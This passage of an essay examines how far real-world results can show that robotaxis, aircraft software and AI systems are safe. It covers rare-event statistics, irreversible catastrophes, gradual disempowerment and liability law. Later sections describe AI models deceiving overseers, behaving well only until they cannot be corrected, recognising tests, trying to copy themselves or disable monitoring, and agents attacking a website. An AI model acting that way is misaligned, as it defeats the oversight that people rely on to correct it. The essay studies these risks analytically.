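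Waymo counts fatal crashes as serious, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. (It doesn't classify a crash as serious until it has the police report.) That is too few to show whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The best evidence that they do is indirect. With 95 percent fewer serious crashes, the cars would kill as many people as human drivers do only if those crashes were unusually deadly.

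Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

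### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers face a much harder version of the problem, because some safety-critical equipment on airliners must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure. One copy of the equipment's software would need 342,000 years to run that long, and ten thousand copies running at once would need 34 years.

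At NASA, Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One way is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over the first six bugs. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

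Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each decision. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 percent of the failures affect both versions, perhaps because both teams misread the same requirement, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment could establish independence at such low rates.

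Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing people can do, so they did not set a universal one. In a 2011 retrospective, they wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checker that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. For a superhuman system, a trustworthy checker may be the hardest part to build.

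They also suggest looking for evidence, such as a mathematical proof, that software has no faults at all and so would never fail, however long it ran. This may work for a short program that shuts down a reactor. It is much less promising for a driverless car, because nobody can write down exactly what good driving requires in every situation.

### New software and new roads

All these calculations assume the system stays the same. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo has published a response, saying that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, that recent miles make up most of its total, and that it tests every release separately before using it.

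Pooling miles across software versions is a reasonable way to measure Waymo's overall effect, but it gives much weaker evidence about the latest version. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a version used across the fleet for eight weeks would cover about 32 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would still be 9.4 per 100 million miles, almost nine times the human rate. More common harms are easier to monitor. At Waymo's usual rate, there would be about 21 injury crashes over the same distance, so a version with twice that rate would probably stand out.

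A small chance of a bad update can matter more than the whole earlier record. Suppose an update to self-driving cars has a 2 percent chance of introducing a fault that kills one person every million miles. That chance alone adds 2 expected deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the rate for human drivers, even if the previous version was perfect. The earlier miles are evidence about how careful the company is, but they can't rule out a fault introduced after the cars drove them.

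Moving to a new setting weakens the record as evidence in the same way. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, but its crash comparison covers only surface streets. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In another incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

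### Near misses and minor crashes

According to Waymo, those incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a crash record would not include them. Near misses like these are useful because they happen more often than deaths and can expose a particular fault before it kills anyone. People also don't need to drive better than a Waymo to see that it should not be in a closed construction zone. Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May, and the regulator could tell from the new incidents that the corrections had not worked.

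Near misses are harder to turn into a death rate. Somebody has to decide how close counts as a near miss, and nobody knows how often human drivers enter closed construction zones or what share of those entries end in a death. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles for autonomous vehicles, close to the figure for human drivers of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. But it warns against comparing the two directly, because the first includes near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to the police.

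Evaluators can use minor crashes, which are easier to define, to predict serious ones if the ratio between the two is stable. In Waymo's human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. The gap is probably too large to be chance, so Waymo's crashes seem to be milder than human drivers' crashes as well as rarer.

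Here the human ratio of deaths to minor crashes was too pessimistic, but it could be too optimistic for another system, because machines can make different mistakes from people. A car that almost never scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to see a stationary lorry at high speed would look very safe if judged by its minor crashes.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Language models have a version of this problem because developers test them on perhaps thousands of questions before people ask them billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, propose a way to estimate how models will behave at the larger scale.

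A model can give different answers to the same question, so a question that gets a safe answer today may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous one. For a specific dangerous answer, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear. They then fit a line to how the risk rises across the ten riskiest questions in the test set, and extend it to estimate the highest risk in a larger set of questions.

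The fitted line follows a power law. If p is the chance of a dangerous answer to the riskiest question, then −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose that factor is one half:

| Number of questions | −ln p for the riskiest question | Chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
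| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But 100,000 questions of the same kind would probably include one that often got a dangerous answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including some with much smaller test sets, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

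An error of a factor of ten is large for most purposes, but an estimate that rough can still distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million. The bigger uncertainty is how far the line can be extended. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, but going from 1,000 questions to a billion is a millionfold increase. The line also depends on only ten questions, so an unusual test set can tilt it.

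The method also assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions. People attempting misuse will try another approach when one fails, and ordinary users will find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues did not test either kind of change. They suggest updating the forecasts based on real use after release, which would help if the questions changed slowly.

Other researchers have found ways to measure a rare risk with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe copy of a model, one that often gives harmful answers. Researchers sample the copy's answers and weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful answers about 95 percent of the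 time.

These methods can find a rare answer only if researchers have defined what they are looking for. Jones and colleagues could search for instructions for making chlorine gas because they knew which words the instructions would contain. They could not have searched this way for a method of making a poison that no chemist had thought of.

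## Irreversible harms: results that come too late to use

The sixth condition also requires bad results to be mild enough to survive. After a robotaxi crash, the company and the regulator can still change the cars. Some harms would leave nobody able to change anything, so measuring them accurately wouldn't help.

### The argument from irreversibility

The argument against relying on results for such harms has four steps:

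1. Evaluators can score a system by its outcomes only after those outcomes have happened.
2. For the gravest harms, the outcome they would be scoring is the harm they want to prevent.
3. Once it has happened, people can't undo it or act on what they have learned, and in the worst case nobody is left to try.
4. The evidence for deciding whether to use the system must therefore come beforehand.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to risks that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to cope with wild animals, epidemics and wars by trial and error, and humanity as a whole recovered from these disasters, terrible as they were for their victims. Doctors still learn this way, because one patient's death can improve the treatment of the next, but trial and error stops working when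 the harm reaches everyone who could have learned from it.

Bostrom's earliest man-made example is the first atomic explosion. Some people worried beforehand that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk at the time, since people can only act on what they know. They had to settle the question by calculation, because a test would have answered it only after the risk had been taken. Later, some physicists asked whether particle accelerators could destroy the planet. Cosmic rays have always collided at higher energies than accelerators reach, which gave some evidence that accelerators were safe, but there is no similar natural record for a new kind of AI system.

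Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the argument about AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argues that developers can learn a lot from weak systems, because people survive their failures. But at some point developers will run a system that could kill everyone if its goals are wrong, and they must get that "first critical try" right. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, which is how science usually works. He also thinks failure is close to certain on the current path. The argument from irreversibility doesn't depend on that prediction, only on a realistic chance that some system could do this much harm.

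### What twenty clean years are worth

Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence of safety. Suppose an optimist thinks a technology carries no risk of catastrophe, and a pessimist thinks the risk is 1 percent a year. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is 100 percent if the optimist is right and 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, if the pessimist is right. This record therefore favours the optimist by a factor of only about 1.2. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely would still give the pessimist a 45 percent chance of being right.

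A high yearly risk of irreversible harm is easier to rule out than a low one. Twenty years without such harm are about 8 times as likely if there is no risk as if the risk is 10 percent a year. But by the rule of three, ruling out a 1 percent yearly risk with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 years without harm. Past years without harm are even weaker evidence about the future if the technology keeps becoming more powerful.

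### Do survivors see a misleadingly safe past?

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that a clean record can make the world look safer than it is. The paper mainly discusses natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists often estimate from the geological record. Nobody can find a record of a disaster that would have prevented humans from existing, so the record leaves out the worst cases.

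In one of their examples, a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People are then alive on 550 planets, and only 50 of these (9 percent) have had the catastrophe. Survivors who took 9 percent as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

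The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* (tobycrisford, 2022) disputes this, though its author is very unsure of the conclusion. In its thought experiment, a catastrophe kills nobody but sometimes turns the sky permanently green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, so it is evidence of a low rate. The two effects cancel exactly, so people should estimate the rate by counting the catastrophes on record. If survival works like the blue sky, the same is true of extinction risks.

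The post uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that survival can be evidence, despite the objection that nobody could have observed the alternative. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives and has to play again, with either the same gun or the other one. Someone who thinks survival is no evidence has no reason to keep the same gun. But players who keep it have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, and players who switch have about one chance in 1,000.

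The roulette example is persuasive, at least for making decisions, because ignoring survival would get most players killed. According to the post, the original argument does work if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. It is hard to say why anyone should choose that comparison.

The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence makes little practical difference for AI. If it does count, twenty years without a catastrophe favour "no risk" over "1 percent a year" by a factor of 1.2. If it doesn't, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, the factor is exactly 1, because any survivors would have seen no catastrophe, whatever the risk was.

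Evidence from beyond Earth can sometimes avoid the problem. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered disasters outside human control that would destroy a planet. If these were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but Earth formed relatively late. They calculated with 99.9 percent confidence that such disasters happen at most once in a billion years. This limit does not apply to dangers that people create, and we have no data from other planets on how often AI causes catastrophes.

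### Slow change while the figures look good

Results can also come too late without any sudden disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even while AI systems did what their users asked. It argues that these institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want.

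Suppose people receive 60 percent of a country's income, roughly the share that American workers have received for over a century. AI then makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, while people's income grows by 3 percent. After 20 years, people's income is 81 percent higher, and the results have looked good every year. But their share of the country's income has fallen to 16 percent, and they may have lost much of their power to influence firms and governments along with it. By the time they want to change course, they may no longer be able to.

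Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking human influence directly. Statisticians could report AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and measure what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make. They could also track how complicated laws have become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. These measures would be useful, but somebody would have to decide which changes are dangerous. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may have lost control of its business, or may just have saved its managers time. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell such cases apart, and when the loss of human influence becomes critical, as open research questions.

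In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano thinks there may be no clear moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. For a while, people really would be getting richer, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the situation was good or bad.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out conflict. Societies react to new technologies, and people who expect to lose from AI could organise against it long before they lost their influence. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that worsens the loss of influence but not the feedback that could slow or reverse it. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social upheaval before such AI exists.

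This is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't. They also point out that even the worst governments in history depended on human labour, which gave past resistance a strength that AI might remove. Resistance would have to succeed while people still had that strength, so they would need to act on early indicators rather than wait for the final result.

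### Harm that nobody notices

A harm can also last for years because nobody measures it. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends too little pain relief for patients who speak the local language poorly. The hospital could correct this within a day if it knew, and a survey of those patients would probably reveal it.

The hospital was judging the system by too few results, and collecting more would solve the problem, so this case is not an argument against judging AI by results. More data would also help with slow disempowerment if people acted on it early enough. It would help much less with a sudden catastrophe, because the most informative result is the catastrophe itself.

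### Harms too large to pay for

Courts have a similar problem with very large harms, because they normally order compensation only after an accident. The threat of having to pay should make companies careful in advance, but Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this threat works badly when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 as if it cost $30,000, because that is all a court can take.

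In Shavell's model, an injurer who spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing an accident with losses L. The best level of care for society minimises the total expected cost:

x + p(x) × L

An injurer who is indifferent to risk and whose assets A are less than L will instead minimise:

x + p(x) × A

Suppose an electricity company worth $100 million runs a nuclear plant with a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cause $5 billion in damage. A safety system costing $10 million would halve that chance. It would prevent $25 million in expected damage, so it is well worth buying. But the company can lose only $100 million, so the system would reduce its expected liability by just $500,000, and the company has no financial reason to buy it.

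The legal scholar Gabriel Weil applies this point to AI in Noema. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company that made it, so an even larger disaster wouldn't cost the company more.

Companies also have little reason to insure against such losses voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward damages that a court could never have collected. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) notes that an asset requirement discourages risky activity by people who couldn't pay for the harm, but it can also exclude people whose activity is worth the risk. No company could own enough to pay for human extinction, and nobody would be left to compensate.

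### Penalising near misses

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that revealed such a risk, a court could award punitive damages on top of the victims' compensation.

Suppose a fault in an AI system has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $50 million accident and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $1 billion a year in expected harm. The smaller accidents happen once in ten years on average, so a court would have to add about $10 billion in damages to each one to make the company bear that cost. Many companies couldn't pay that, which brings back Shavell's problem. If the smaller accidents happened every year, adding $1 billion each time would be enough.

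Weil concedes that the proposal would work poorly if near misses were rare, and that companies might learn to prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the larger risk. To discourage this, the damages should depend on how strongly the two risks are correlated. American courts have no precedent for awarding punitive damages for harm that hasn't happened, and they normally require malice or recklessness. The change would therefore probably need new legislation.

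Weil was still making the case in February 2026, in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), and also called for compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil rejects the view that liability should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. But a court applying the proposal would need an estimate of how likely the catastrophe was, and an insurer would need one to set a premium. Neither could base that estimate on past catastrophes, so both would have to ask experts.

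### When small failures give warning

The best reply to the argument from irreversibility is that large failures usually follow smaller ones of the same kind, so people can learn from results before the worst happens. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) gives car testing as an example. Companies deliberately crash cars in tests and then try new models on quiet roads, where a steering fault will probably show up. The worst case is usually a few accidents and a recall.

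Small failures are a good guide to large ones when the same fault causes both and only luck determines the damage. Worn brakes, for example, may fail in an empty car park or beside a school. If most failures are mild, engineers will probably see several before a terrible one.

Other large failures have no small version. Christiano describes a world in which many automated systems depend on each other and work well in ordinary conditions. A war or cyberattack then pushes a few of them outside the conditions they were trained for, and their failures cause others to fail. Earlier breakdowns of single systems might not reveal this risk. If people are good at fixing small problems early, there may also be no medium-sized failures to warn them of the largest.

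A capable AI system might also behave well only while people can still correct it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king whose elder daughters flatter him until he gives them his kingdom. There may be no small failures to serve as a warning, just as an embezzler who plans to steal once and disappear has no reason to take small sums first. Developers can keep failures survivable by limiting what a system controls, but good behaviour under those limits is weak evidence about what it would do without them.

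Even a fall in the number of small failures can mislead. Suppose a developer finds 40 deceptive acts a month by its AI agents, retrains them and then finds four. The agents may have gone from 50 deceptive acts a month to five, with the developer catching 80 percent both before and after retraining. Or they may still deceive people 50 times a month and get caught only 8 percent of the time. Karnofsky compares this with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had run a sophisticated doping programme.

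Nobody knows how likely AI systems are to wait for an opportunity in this way. Christiano gives reasons on both sides. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, and such a system would also try to do well in training. But training changes systems gradually, so developers might get one that does roughly what they want before it is sophisticated enough to deceive them.

Recent failures partly support the reply. In 2022 Karnofsky worried that AI systems were too weak to show researchers much of the behaviour they needed to study. Since then, models running simulated shops have lied to suppliers, and OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face a warning shot. Some dangerous behaviour clearly appears while people can still respond. But evaluators can't see the failures that systems manage to hide. A system waiting for an opportunity to do harm could have the same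 clean record as one that would never take it, and evaluators couldn't tell them apart however many more clean results they collected.

### Evidence before the event

If real-world results would come too late to show whether a system is safe, developers need other evidence. They can organise it into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its model can't design a dangerous virus, that safeguards would block the attempt if it could, and that staff would notice in time if the safeguards failed. Reviewers then examine the evidence for each claim and look for dangers the developer missed.

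A safety case depends on the judgment of the people who write and review it. Britain's Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record had made them less careful in looking for what could cause this kind of disaster.

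Stress tests put a system in situations where it is likely to fail. For example, researchers can give a model a fake chance to copy itself to another computer or switch off its monitoring, and see whether it tries. They can count how often the model fails, and the failures are ones people can survive. Yudkowsky argues that such tests help only if researchers correctly predict which problems will appear later, produce them early, and find solutions that still work on more powerful systems. Researchers could fail at any of these steps, and each requires a judgment about systems that don't exist yet.

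A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and fully control their pollution only during those tests. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. AI developers can likewise compare a model's common behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, but they can't safely give it a real chance to take control. They have to use a fake chance instead, and experts have to judge whether it was convincing.

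Studying a model's internals might help with this, because researchers could look for signs of deception in how the model computes its answers, even if it behaves perfectly. Karnofsky thinks a model could in principle arrange its internals to mislead researchers, but that this would be much harder than behaving deceptively. Researchers can test such a lie detector on statements they already know to be false, but they then have to judge whether it would also catch a lie about something only the model understands.

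People can recognise some dangers without superhuman skill. Any engineer who found a plan to disable the monitoring software would be worried, however advanced the model. A plan built on unfamiliar ideas is much harder to interpret. People could wait to see whether AlphaZero won after its strangest moves, but researchers studying a dangerous model would have to decide what its plans meant before seeing how they turned out.
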